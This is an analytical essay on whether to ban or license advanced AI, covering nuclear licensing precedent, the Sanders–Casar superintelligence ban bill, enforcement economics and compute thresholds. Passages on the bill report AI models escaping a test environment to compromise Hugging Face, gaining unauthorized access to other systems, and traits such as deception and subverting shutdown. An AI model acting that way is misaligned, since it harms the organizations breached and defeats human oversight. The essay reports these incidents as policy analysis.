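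Meeting this burden of proof can be very expensive. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design certification. It applied at the end of 2016 and received the certification in January 2023. The certification didn't authorize anyone to build a reactor at a particular site.

In February 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, after more than thirty years without approving a new one. That gap resembles a ban, but by the end of 2018 the commission had issued combined construction and operating licences for 14 reactors. Only the two at Vogtle have been completed, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024.

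However, 12 of those 14 reactors were never completed, even though the regulator had approved them. Two in South Carolina ran so far over budget that their owners abandoned them half-built, and the owners of the other ten never started construction. During the long gap before 2012, slower growth in electricity demand and high building costs had already discouraged utilities from applying. Safety rules account for some of those costs, but how much is disputed. The nuclear record therefore shows that almost nothing may get built under a licensing system, but it does not prove that licensing was the main cause.

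A licence can also become stricter in practice while the law stays in force. American utilities built more than a hundred reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, then built hardly any for decades under the same act, as the cost of satisfying the rules rose and companies became less willing to pay it.

An AI authority that demanded the same standard of proof might approve even less. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown partly from how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a general-purpose AI, so a developer might spend years and billions of dollars without producing the required evidence. Aguirre would consider this the intended result, because he hopes his licensing terms will hold back AGI until someone can control it.

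### Can anyone certify a system that does everything?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), think the problem goes beyond missing evidence. Engineers test a product for a defined purpose under defined conditions, such as whether a bridge will carry a certain number of lorries in a certain wind. An AGI is supposed to do any task in any setting, so there is no comparable list of conditions to test. On this view, a safety certificate for an AGI would be meaningless, and developers should instead build systems with a clear purpose.

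One reply is that an authority could certify models against specific dangers, such as helping amateurs make nerve gas. Experts could judge this reasonably well without testing everything else the model does. S. 5616 takes this approach. It could work well for dangers people have already thought of, but MIRI's complaint about loss of control shows how easily a list can leave out an important one. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed.

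An authority could also license a general-purpose model for a specific use. Under ControlAI's application licence, a developer would have to declare what it wanted to use a model for and in which industry. The authority could then test an AI tax adviser, for example, on the tax advice it gives. This would help with ordinary failures, such as wrong advice about pensions, but the model would still have all its other abilities. If it were capable of hacking a bank, the declared purpose wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

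Gebru and Torres's objection is much stronger against licensing superintelligence than against licensing a somewhat better chatbot. Governments license doctors, even though doctors are also general-purpose and nobody can test them in every situation. But the examiners know at least as much as the candidates and have long experience of how human doctors go wrong, and a bad doctor can treat only a limited number of patients in a day. A licensing authority would have similar advantages with a weak AI model but would lose them as models became more capable.

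### Who benefits from a licence?

Licensing could also make the largest AI companies more powerful. Neel Guha and colleagues raise this concern in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). A company with hundreds of lawyers can afford a long application, while a start-up might run out of money before it gets an answer. The established companies may then capture the regulator, which depends on them for information and might hire its staff from them.

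There are reasons to take seriously the concern that licensing would favour established AI companies. Altman was running one of the leading AI companies when he asked the Senate for a licensing system. The two dozen contributors to Frontier AI Regulation included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all of them endorsed every claim. Frontier AI Regulation also acknowledges that regulation can strengthen established companies even when the regulator has enough expertise. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would apply to its own models and would make models unusually hard to block.

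A high compute threshold answers part of the objection, because a start-up training a small model would never need to apply. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies to help smaller companies comply. But if chips keep getting cheaper, ordinary companies will eventually reach any fixed threshold. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but the change would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. A threshold that now affects only a few very large companies could therefore later burden their smaller competitors.

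Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making officials wait before they join companies they regulated, rotating them between posts and relying on independent experts. Higher pay might also help, and the Great American AI Act draft would let the government pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. ControlAI would fund its regulator through fees from the companies it oversees, as the United States partly does with drug regulation. Fees would protect the regulator from budget cuts but also make it financially dependent on the industry.

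For people worried mainly about superintelligence, regulatory capture matters more than a lack of competition. Inspectors can watch three companies more easily than three hundred, so a concentrated industry might make a strict licence easier to enforce. But those three companies would have much to gain from weakening the licence's requirements, and an authority that had come to share their outlook could approve a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

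## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines the two

A law can limit the harm a captured regulator does if it bans some systems outright, so that the regulator has no power to approve them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, does this. It would permanently ban superintelligence and any AI that shows certain warning signs of it. It would also pause work on other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to license them.

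Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, before its text was public. They introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors narrowed their definition during those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary that Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reproduced in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

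Both versions also treat AI as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, even if it does badly at other things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has a similar definition. The sponsors narrowed this wording too, from AI that could undermine the US government in the summary to only AI that could overthrow it in the press release. A system that flooded an election with convincing fake videos might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

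| System | "Match or exceed" (3 September) | "Exceeds" (23 September) |
|---|---|---|
| A program that beats every grandmaster at chess | Legal | Legal |
| AI as good as a typical adult at most mental work, but no better | Banned | Legal |
| AI that beats typical adults at law, medicine and coding, but not in most other fields | Probably banned | Legal |
| AI that beats the best experts in nearly every field | Banned | Banned |
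| A specialised AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Banned | Banned |

AI that equals a typical adult at most mental work is AGI by many definitions, so the early wording would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the early wording would probably have made Astra illegal. Under the later wording, a prosecutor would have to show that Astra was better than people in most domains.

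Neither description specifies which people AI should be compared with. A good chatbot may already know more than a typical adult about most school subjects, but it would have to improve a lot to beat the best historian, chemist and tax lawyer. The table compares AI with typical adults where possible, and a court that chose experts instead would find far fewer systems illegal.

The summary also covered AI that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level, a phrase missing from the press release. Without such a rule, a developer could keep a model just below the legal limit by leaving out a feature that a customer could easily add, such as long-term memory.

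### The warning signs

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these, and press coverage identifies five. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among them the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, mentions two others, the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers and the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors' announcement of 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), said the ban would also cover the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

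A single trait is enough to make a system illegal. As Reason describes the text, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. The ban on possession could affect someone who downloaded a model years earlier, or safety researchers who study dangerous abilities. The ban on funding could affect investors. The ban on deployment covers use inside the company, unlike the deployment restrictions in the two earlier Senate bills, S. 5616 and S. 2938.

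The list resembles ControlAI's plan to forbid named abilities, and it has the same weakness, since ordinary behaviour can fit the description of a dangerous ability. For example, a model deceives humans when it bluffs at poker or claims to have finished a task it never started. The sponsors presumably mean more serious deception, but someone would have to decide how serious it must be for the ban to apply.

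The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. For other systems, the sponsors say it would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could make a model legal again by removing the forbidden trait. This may be hard, because a model trained to refuse requests for help with hacking may still be able to hack, and users often find ways around refusals. It is also unclear whether such training would satisfy the bill, which forbids systems that display a trait but describes the research trait as a "capacity", something a model could have without ever using it.

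### The pause and the permits

The pause applies to advanced models even if they have none of these traits. The House version covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is ten times the main limit in the draft treaty and a tenth of the threshold in S. 5616 and S. 2938. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could perform that many operations in a little over a day. Under the House version, a company could still train a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call.

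The pause is a moratorium that would end once the department was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. These conditions are administrative, so officials could meet them even if nobody had learned anything new about controlling AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, by contrast, would keep its prohibition in place until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe. The bill's bans on superintelligence and on systems with a warning sign would stay in force after the pause ended.

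Under the permit system that would follow, a developer would submit a plan before starting work and would need final approval before releasing the model to the public, Roll Call reports. Tom's Guide adds that companies would need authorization to develop or distribute the models. The bill thus restores the prior approval requirement that the four senators dropped in S. 5616 and applies it before both development and release.

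*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that laboratories would also have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. If a model seemed dangerous, the department could order the company to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. A board of AI experts would advise the department but wouldn't run it.

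Wilkins also reports that the secretary could change the threshold for an "advanced" model as the technology developed. Under S. 2938, a new definition would need a resolution of Congress. As better training methods reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability, the secretary could lower the threshold to keep equally capable models under supervision. But a secretary who disliked the permit system could also raise the threshold until almost nobody needed a permit.

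Suppose the department approves a company's plan for a better coding assistant, but tests after training show that the model can also break into well-defended computer networks. The permit presumably wouldn't protect the company, because the bill bans anyone from possessing a system with a forbidden trait. The company would have to remove the ability or give up the model, and might lose everything it had spent on training.

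This makes the bill stricter than licensing alone, since even a regulator friendly to the industry couldn't legally approve a forbidden system. But the department that issues permits would also enforce the ban, so it would have to judge whether a particular model was forbidden. Officials who had come to share the industry's outlook could decide that a model accelerated AI research, but not "greatly". The permanent ban therefore offers less protection against regulatory capture than it appears to, unless courts or outside experts can challenge such decisions.

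### Penalties for companies and people

Companies that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Tom's Guide reports that a company could also lose its authorization to operate, and that the government could confiscate intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

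Some company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, as could individuals with no connection to a company, such as someone training a model independently. Wilkins reports that the bill could also ban employees from working in the industry for ten years. An engineer with no say over the company's decisions would therefore probably have more reason to fear this ban than prison.

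The sponsors compare the Act's prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Act's prison terms are twice as long as the maximum in S. 5616, which applies only to people who knowingly release a prohibited model.

The threat of dissolution would also be harder for a rich company to ignore than the minimum fine in S. 2938, which it could budget for. But the government might be reluctant to dissolve a company if hospitals and the armed forces depended on its models. In practice, the lighter penalties could matter more because officials would be more willing to use them.

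### Would today's models be illegal?

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories already have. He points out that the sponsors themselves say current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the bill's list.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides the best available test of the research claim. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

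If AI accounts for more than half of the extra speed, it raised the pace of progress by at least 50%. At that rate, three years of progress would take two years or less. AI's contribution could be larger, because developers were already using some AI during the earlier period. Many people would call this a great acceleration, but the bill gives no number, so a judge could reasonably disagree.

METR's estimate also has limits as evidence about the bill. It covers only one company, Anthropic, and well-specified tasks are easier for AI than deciding which research questions are worth asking. The estimate measures what happened across the whole company, while the bill applies to the capacity of a particular system, so a prosecutor would still need to show which model was responsible.

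Schlangen thinks the word "automate" makes the case easier, because the bill doesn't require a system to automate research "greatly". But automating the process of AI research could mean doing all of it or any part of it. An old program that automatically tries out different training settings does a small part, and hardly anyone would call it a precursor of superintelligence. METR's finding is much stronger evidence that AI accelerates research than that AI can do all of it alone. The sponsors' press release doesn't settle the matter either, since it makes a political argument and a court would start with the text of the law.

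The evidence on hacking is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk describes this attack and three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Meta acknowledged a similar incident. It would be hard to deny that these models can get around restrictions and hack into computers.

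Schlangen is therefore probably right that some existing models have at least one forbidden trait. Tom's Guide notes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every chatbot, but it could allow most of them and still ban the most capable. Casar seems to accept at least some of this, since he says in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity for AI to develop new AI in place of humans. The sponsors' main evidence that Congress needs to pass the bill is a set of incidents that Schlangen could also use to show that it is too broad.

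He also objects that the bill punishes what systems could do rather than harm they have done. On its own, this objection isn't strong, because American law already restricts who may possess dangerous germs without waiting for an outbreak, and a penalty after a catastrophe would come too late. It is more persuasive against the phrase "could lead to", under which the bill would forbid a trait because it might lead to a superintelligence that might then cause harm. If the six listed traits are only examples, an official could extend that reasoning to almost any improvement in AI, including a better memory.

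### Prison for recklessness

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know about a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. For example, a driver who races past a school is reckless even if he doesn't intend to hit a child.

Applying this to AI is difficult because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The head of a laboratory knows that the next model might be good at hacking. If the laboratory trains it and it is, a prosecutor could argue that the head consciously took the risk. Vague descriptions of the forbidden traits make the problem worse, because even careful people might not know which results to avoid.

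But a law that punished only intentional violations would not cover the accident its supporters fear most, in which a company creates a superintelligence while trying to build a better assistant. The company's executives could truthfully say they never meant to break the law. Such a law could also discourage companies from testing their models, since executives who never looked for dangerous abilities could more easily deny knowing about them.

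The permit system could make the recklessness standard fairer. An executive who followed an approved plan, ran the required tests and stopped when the results looked bad would have good evidence that they took the risk seriously. Congress could also explicitly protect such people from prosecution, while keeping the penalties for anyone who trained a model in secret or hid test results.

### The sponsors' case and a narrower bill

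The sponsors' main reply to their critics is that AI companies have admitted the danger. Their announcement quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to make the companies keep these promises. Casar said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments that reflect each company's own tolerance for risk. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Sanders answered the charge of alarmism by saying he would rather be an alarmist than asleep at the wheel.

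Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he wasn't speaking for his employer. Scholz thinks that an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. The endorsements show that some people in the industry share the sponsors' fear, but they don't address the complaints about how the bill defines the forbidden traits.

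Not everyone who supports restraining superintelligence supports this bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risks seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Others object to an American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements banning superintelligence abroad, but the domestic pause wouldn't depend on them.

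In an interview released on 11 November, after midterm elections that improved the bill's prospects, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Reason reports that he considered it an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract some Republican support. Such a bill could avoid arguments about a new cabinet department, poker bluffs and what counts as human performance. But it would leave developers free to pursue superintelligence by other means, such as a much larger model designed entirely by people.

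When asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term only once and never defines it, according to Reason. A narrower bill would need its own definition. Common Dreams describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Under that definition, the acceleration METR found at Anthropic would probably remain legal, because people were still involved in the research. If Congress instead banned any AI that greatly accelerates research, it would revive the dispute over existing models.

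Congress could instead require a person to approve each important step when an AI helps to build its successor. That would not restrict ordinary coding assistants, but a company could comply by paying someone to approve every step without reviewing it. A limit on how much AI may speed up research would be harder to evade in this way. However, an estimate like METR's compares progress over many months, so inspectors might discover a rapid acceleration only after it had produced several new models.

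## Which is easier to enforce

Under a ban, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is carrying out a forbidden training run or has a system with a forbidden ability. Under a licensing law they have to do the same, because some developers won't apply, and they also have to judge whether the licensed systems are safe and whether their developers are keeping to the terms. A ban therefore looks like less work to enforce, but how much less depends on what it forbids and how willingly developers hand over information.

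### What inspectors have to establish

Fisheries officers enforce both bans and licensing. In a closed season, any trawler with its nets in the water is breaking the law. Under a quota, officers have to board the boat, weigh the catch and compare it with the logbook, and they still have to look for boats without a permit.

| Regime | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|
| Ban above a compute limit | Who has enough chips, and whether anyone used them for a training run above the limit |
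| Ban on named abilities | Who has enough chips, and whether any system has a forbidden ability |
| Licence to train | Who has enough chips, whether each large run has a licence and follows the approved plan, and whether the evidence of safety is good enough |

Counting operations is much easier than testing for abilities. A model that fails a hundred hacking tests might pass the next one with better tools or a differently worded request, so inspectors could rarely be sure that it couldn't hack. To enforce a ban on abilities, they would need much the same experts and tests as a licensing authority, but without its main advantage, that applicants have to supply the evidence. The part of the Sanders and Casar bill that bans systems with warning signs of superintelligence would therefore probably be about as hard to enforce as a licence.

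A ban based on compute has a different problem, because it may also have to cover research. The draft treaty restricts work on better training methods, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) calls verifying this restriction one of the plan's weak points. Scher estimates that the top AI companies have 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and that a broader count including hardware companies might reach 100,000. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work, but someone could still work out a better algorithm at home. If AI systems take over the research, inspectors would instead have to find out what people ask existing models to do.

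The licensing proposals in Congress mostly leave research on training methods alone, so their inspectors would not have to monitor it. But training methods then keep improving, and a threshold based on compute gradually stops covering the models it was meant to cover.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers can tell in advance what it forbids. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what counts as reasonable only when it judges what a driver did. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. He also argued that people are more likely to do what a law intends if they can cheaply work out how it applies to them.

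The draft treaty contains both. Its limit of 10^24 operations is a rule, and Scher and colleagues had to settle many details to make it work. For example, they specify how to count operations in less precise arithmetic, so that a developer can't lower its total by switching number formats. They also had to decide when separate machines form a single cluster, and one of their tests is a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second. These details take effort to draft, but they let the owner of a small cluster find out whether inspectors need to know about it.

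The same treaty contains a standard, which forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. A researcher who has an idea for giving models a better memory can't easily tell whether the standard covers her project. She might abandon harmless work to be safe, or go ahead and learn later that an official thinks her project is forbidden.

Bans and licences can both use either kind of law. *Keep the Future Human* recommends making definitions of forbidden development "as crisp as possible" and having strong institutions handle the grey areas of powerful AI that stays legal. This fits Kaplow's analysis, especially if breaking the ban can lead to prison, because people need to know in advance what they could be imprisoned for.

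A licence also reduces one of the main drawbacks of a standard. If the law requires "adequate safeguards" but no licence, a developer might learn what this means only when a court rules on its finished model. A licensing authority would decide whether the safeguards were adequate before training started, so the developer would know whether it could proceed. Deciding each case separately takes a lot of work, but there are few training runs at the frontier, and a government could probably review a few dozen a year.

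The developer would still know more than the authority about its own model and what a stronger safeguard would cost, and it could exaggerate that cost to get easier terms. A fixed compute limit leaves less room for such bargaining.

### When breaking the law pays

Whether a company obeys either law depends partly on what it could gain by cheating. Let G be the gain from a violation, F the penalty and p the probability that inspectors detect it. If they don't, the company keeps G. If they do, it loses the gain and pays F. For a company that cares only about its average financial result, breaking the law pays when

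(1 − p)G > pF.

The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year-long violation. If a company that violates it has a 90% chance of being caught, the expected fine is about $329 million. The company has a 10% chance of keeping its gain, so cheating is profitable if the gain is more than ten times the expected fine, or about $3.3 billion.

| Chance of detection | Largest gain that a $365 million fine deters |
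|---|---|
| 50% | $365 million |
| 90% | $3.3 billion |
| 99% | $36 billion |

Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% deters as much as making the fine eleven times larger. Even so, $36 billion may not be enough, since Anthropic's computing commitments alone average more than that each year. To deter a gain of $50 billion, the fine would have to be about $15 million a day if the chance of detection were 90%, and $137 million a day if it were 50%.

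The calculation also assumes that a company loses its gain when inspectors catch it, but the company might pay the fine and keep the model, or at least what it learned from building it. If it kept the whole gain, cheating would be profitable whenever G was more than pF, and a 90% chance of detection would deter only gains below about $330 million. Confiscating or destroying the model could therefore matter more than the fine. Either regime could include this power, but regulators would have to use it before the company published the weights.

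Losing the right to operate is a much larger penalty for an established company. If its legal business is worth $200 billion, a 50% chance of detection deters cheating that would gain it up to $200 billion, and even a 10% chance deters cheating that would gain it up to about $22 billion. Licensing has an advantage here because it lets companies build valuable businesses that they would lose if caught cheating. A ban leaves them less to lose, although the draft treaty would still let them earn money from older models. Neither threat would do much to deter a start-up whose only plan was to build superintelligence.

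Prison is different because a company can't serve a sentence for its staff. An engineer might get a bonus from an illegal project, while the owners would get most of the profit. The risk of twenty years in prison, the maximum under the Sanders and Casar bill, would far outweigh that bonus even if he were fairly unlikely to be caught.

The threat of prison could also raise those odds by giving employees a reason to report a project. If each of 200 people on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would. For a team of 20, the chance would be only 18%. A ban would probably prompt more reports than licensing, because everyone on the team would know that the project was illegal. Under a licensing law, an engineer might assume that another department had obtained the permit.

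Penalties are least useful against people who expect an enormous gain. If a company's leaders thought superintelligence would bring them $10 trillion, even with a 90% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed $1.1 trillion to deter them. Sanders and Casar would penalise attempts as well as completed violations, which would at least let prosecutors act before a dangerous model existed.

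In such cases, inspectors have to stop the training run before it finishes. Weekly inspections would be useless against a large data centre that can pass the draft treaty's limit in an afternoon, but they would have several chances to catch a run heading for Aguirre's much higher cap, which takes months to reach. So a strict limit depends more on continuous monitoring. A licensing authority also needs monitoring, but honest developers would already have told it when their runs would start.

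### How compute thresholds age

Training methods have historically improved by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the result of a 10^25-operation training run two years later with 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. If methods improved by a factor of six each year, it would need 10^25 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would not cover the new model in either case.

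Inspectors would also have less equipment to find. A developer needs about 3,900 H100s running at full speed to perform 10^25 operations in thirty days. Two years later, it would need about 430 chips at the slower rate of improvement and 110 at the faster one. Scher says that an H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so the electricity use that inspectors look for would fall from that of about 3,900 homes to that of about 430 or 110.

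If the draft treaty's restrictions on research failed, its monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s would run into the same difficulty. If the computing power needed fell by a factor of three a year, about two chips could do the work of 16 after two years, and less than one could after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

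The If Anyone Builds It web page *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, which accompanies a 2025 book calling for a ban, argues for acting soon. A ban today wouldn't have to intrude much on ordinary people, because leading models need so many specialised chips and so much electricity. The page suggests that in ten years, meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop. Better algorithms alone probably wouldn't make that possible. Even if they became three times as efficient every year for ten years, a laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need more than five years to match the result of a training run that takes 10^25 operations today. But faster chips could close much of the remaining gap, and secret development on laptops would be as hard for a licensing authority to police as for inspectors enforcing a ban.

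Either regime can lower its threshold to keep up, and how quickly depends mostly on who has the power to do so. The draft treaty, a ban, lets one official lower it immediately in an emergency, and the Sanders and Casar bill leaves the decision to a cabinet secretary. S. 2938, which is closer to a licensing law, requires a resolution of Congress to do so. If that took two years, the old threshold would be nine times too high at the slower rate of improvement and 36 times too high at the faster one.

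Legislators could avoid the delay by writing an automatic reduction of the threshold into the law, perhaps by two-thirds each year, but they would have to guess the rate. If they assumed methods would improve threefold each year and the actual improvement was sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years.

Lowering the threshold is probably easier politically under a licensing law. A developer between the old and new thresholds would only have to apply for a permit, whereas under a ban its next project could become a crime. But a lower licensing threshold would also bring in more applications, and the authority might not have enough experts to examine them. Inspectors enforcing a ban would have more places to search but no extra models to assess.

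Compute could also become a bad guide to what a model can do. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that better algorithms might make compute caps largely irrelevant, and that governments would then need more detailed rules based on risks or abilities. This would make a ban much less simple to enforce, because inspectors would have to start testing models. A licensing authority would already employ people to do this.

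### Is every large training run suspect?

Supporters of a ban can argue that it is simpler to enforce because any large training run is suspect. Once inspectors find one, they don't have to decide whether the model is safe or the company's promises are good enough. This is an advantage because experts can argue for months about whether a model might deceive its operators, but they should usually be able to agree on whether a run used more than 10^24 operations.

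But inspectors first have to tell whether chips are illegally training a new model or legally running an older one. Scher describes several ways to do this, all at an early stage of research. One is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together have to exchange updates constantly, while chips answering users' questions exchange very little. Another is to make the owner declare what the chips did, then repeat a small part of the work elsewhere to see whether the results match.

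A licensing authority would need similar methods to check that a company trained the model it had described and not a larger one. Aguirre's plan, which combines a ban with licences, uses the same compute reports for both. Developers would report the compute for any model that uses more than 10^25 operations or runs at more than 10^18 operations a second, about what 1,000 H100s can do. The reports would start as quarterly estimates and later become figures certified by the hardware. An inspector could use them to see whether a model was above the cap or which licensing requirements applied to it.

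A ban and a licensing regime could use the same hardware controls. Aguirre suggests chips that perform a set amount of work and then stop until a regulator renews their permission. A licensing authority would renew it for approved training, while an authority enforcing a ban would refuse to renew it for any large run. Aguirre points out that phones and laptops already have hardware security that generally works well. But a phone's owner usually wants its security to work, whereas a government hiding an AI project would want to break the chips' security and could spend a lot of money trying. Scher considers current chips too insecure for this kind of opponent.

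Finding chips and data centres is about equally hard under a ban or a licensing system. Large sites are easy to find because they use so much electricity, and companies often announce them. Small sites are hard to find whether they are banned or only unlicensed.

A licensing law gives developers a reason to disclose their work, because a company that wants a permit has to reveal its plans, chips and test results. The company also has a reason to keep good records, since it may need them for its next application. Aguirre's exemptions from strict liability also reward good records. Under a complete ban, a company considering a forbidden training run would gain nothing by telling an inspector.

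This argument is weaker against a ban that leaves a lot of AI legal. Under the draft treaty, the owner of a large data centre would have to declare it to keep earning money from existing models. That gives the owner a strong reason to disclose the chips, but not a secret plan for using them. Scher also worries that the United States and China might each hide some chips before inspections began. Offering them licences would not remove their military reasons for doing so.

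Licensed companies could also hide illegal work among their legal work. A company with permission to train large models has a legitimate reason to own 100,000 chips, employ hundreds of researchers and use as much electricity as a city. If it secretly trained an unapproved model, inspectors would have to distinguish that run from the approved ones. Under a ban, the same company would have no lawful reason to train at that scale, so one reliable sign of a large run would justify an investigation.

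A licensing authority could make such cheating harder by placing inspectors inside the company. American nuclear power stations already have resident inspectors who walk around, read the daily logs and talk to staff, and Scher suggests something similar for AI companies under a treaty. With only a few licensed developers, this would be affordable, and the inspectors would learn what normal work looked like. They would not help find a developer that had never applied.

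## Stigma: what a ban does to a technology's reputation

Inspectors will probably miss some secret projects, so supporters of a ban also hope that people will refuse to work on them. A rule without exceptions is clear to everyone. Once people agree that nobody should build superintelligence, a researcher who tries loses the respect of her colleagues, much as a chemist would if she made nerve gas. Talented people then take other jobs, investors put their money elsewhere and friendly governments stop cooperating, even if inspectors would never have found the project.

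Stigma also raises a secret project's costs, even if the project is never caught. Suppose it needs 200 engineers, and each wants an extra $500,000 to do disgraceful work, adding $100 million in total. With a 10% chance of detection, a fine of $365 million (the minimum under S. 2938 for a year-long violation) deters violations worth up to about $41 million. The extra pay raises that to about $152 million. But $100 million is too little to deter a company that expects to make trillions, so stigma can stop that company only if enough of the people it needs refuse to do the work at any salary.

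### "No gas" and "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave the classic argument for simple prohibitions in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He wanted to explain how enemies who barely communicate can still keep to a shared limit, as the main powers in Europe did in the Second World War by not using poison gas. A rule of "no gas" was clear to both sides without any guessing. If they had allowed "some gas", perhaps only against soldiers or only in defence, each side would have had to guess which version the other had in mind, and a wrong guess could have ended all restraint.

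Schelling tried the idea on small, informal groups. In one game, two people who couldn't talk to each other each claimed a share of $100, and got nothing if their claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 claimed exactly $50. In another, players acted as rival commanders and chose where on a map their troops should stop. Twenty-eight chose the river, while the other 15 drew 14 different lines. An option that stands out in this way is now called a focal point.

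He thought the same logic kept atomic weapons out of the Korean War. Both sides could recognise the difference between atomic bombs and other weapons, but they would have found it much harder to settle on a limit to the size of the bombs without talking.

The limits that inspectors could measure are matters of degree, more like "some gas" than "no gas", even though "no superintelligence" sounds absolute. The main proposals set their thresholds at 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 operations. Schelling noticed that bargainers like round numbers, but all of these are round and none stands out from the rest. A government that wanted a bigger model could always ask why the limit shouldn't be ten times higher. A rule that no AI may design its successor would differ in kind from the alternatives, though Congress would have trouble defining it.

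Governments can negotiate a treaty openly and write 10^24 into it, so they depend less on focal points than armies at war do. A more serious difficulty is that Schelling's account relies on retaliation. In a later passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he says the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed gas in war, doesn't by itself explain why the armies didn't use gas. The protocol offered a rule that each side could keep as long as the other did. An army knows when it has been gassed, but a government might not know about a secret training run. If it did find out, building its own superintelligence in retaliation would add to the danger.

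Schelling does offer some encouragement to countries that want to go first. In one of his games, a player proposed a letter just before the organiser banned further communication, and most players on both sides then chose that letter because no other had been suggested. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to support a global ban. A British law couldn't stop American or Chinese developers, but it could give other governments an obvious rule to copy.

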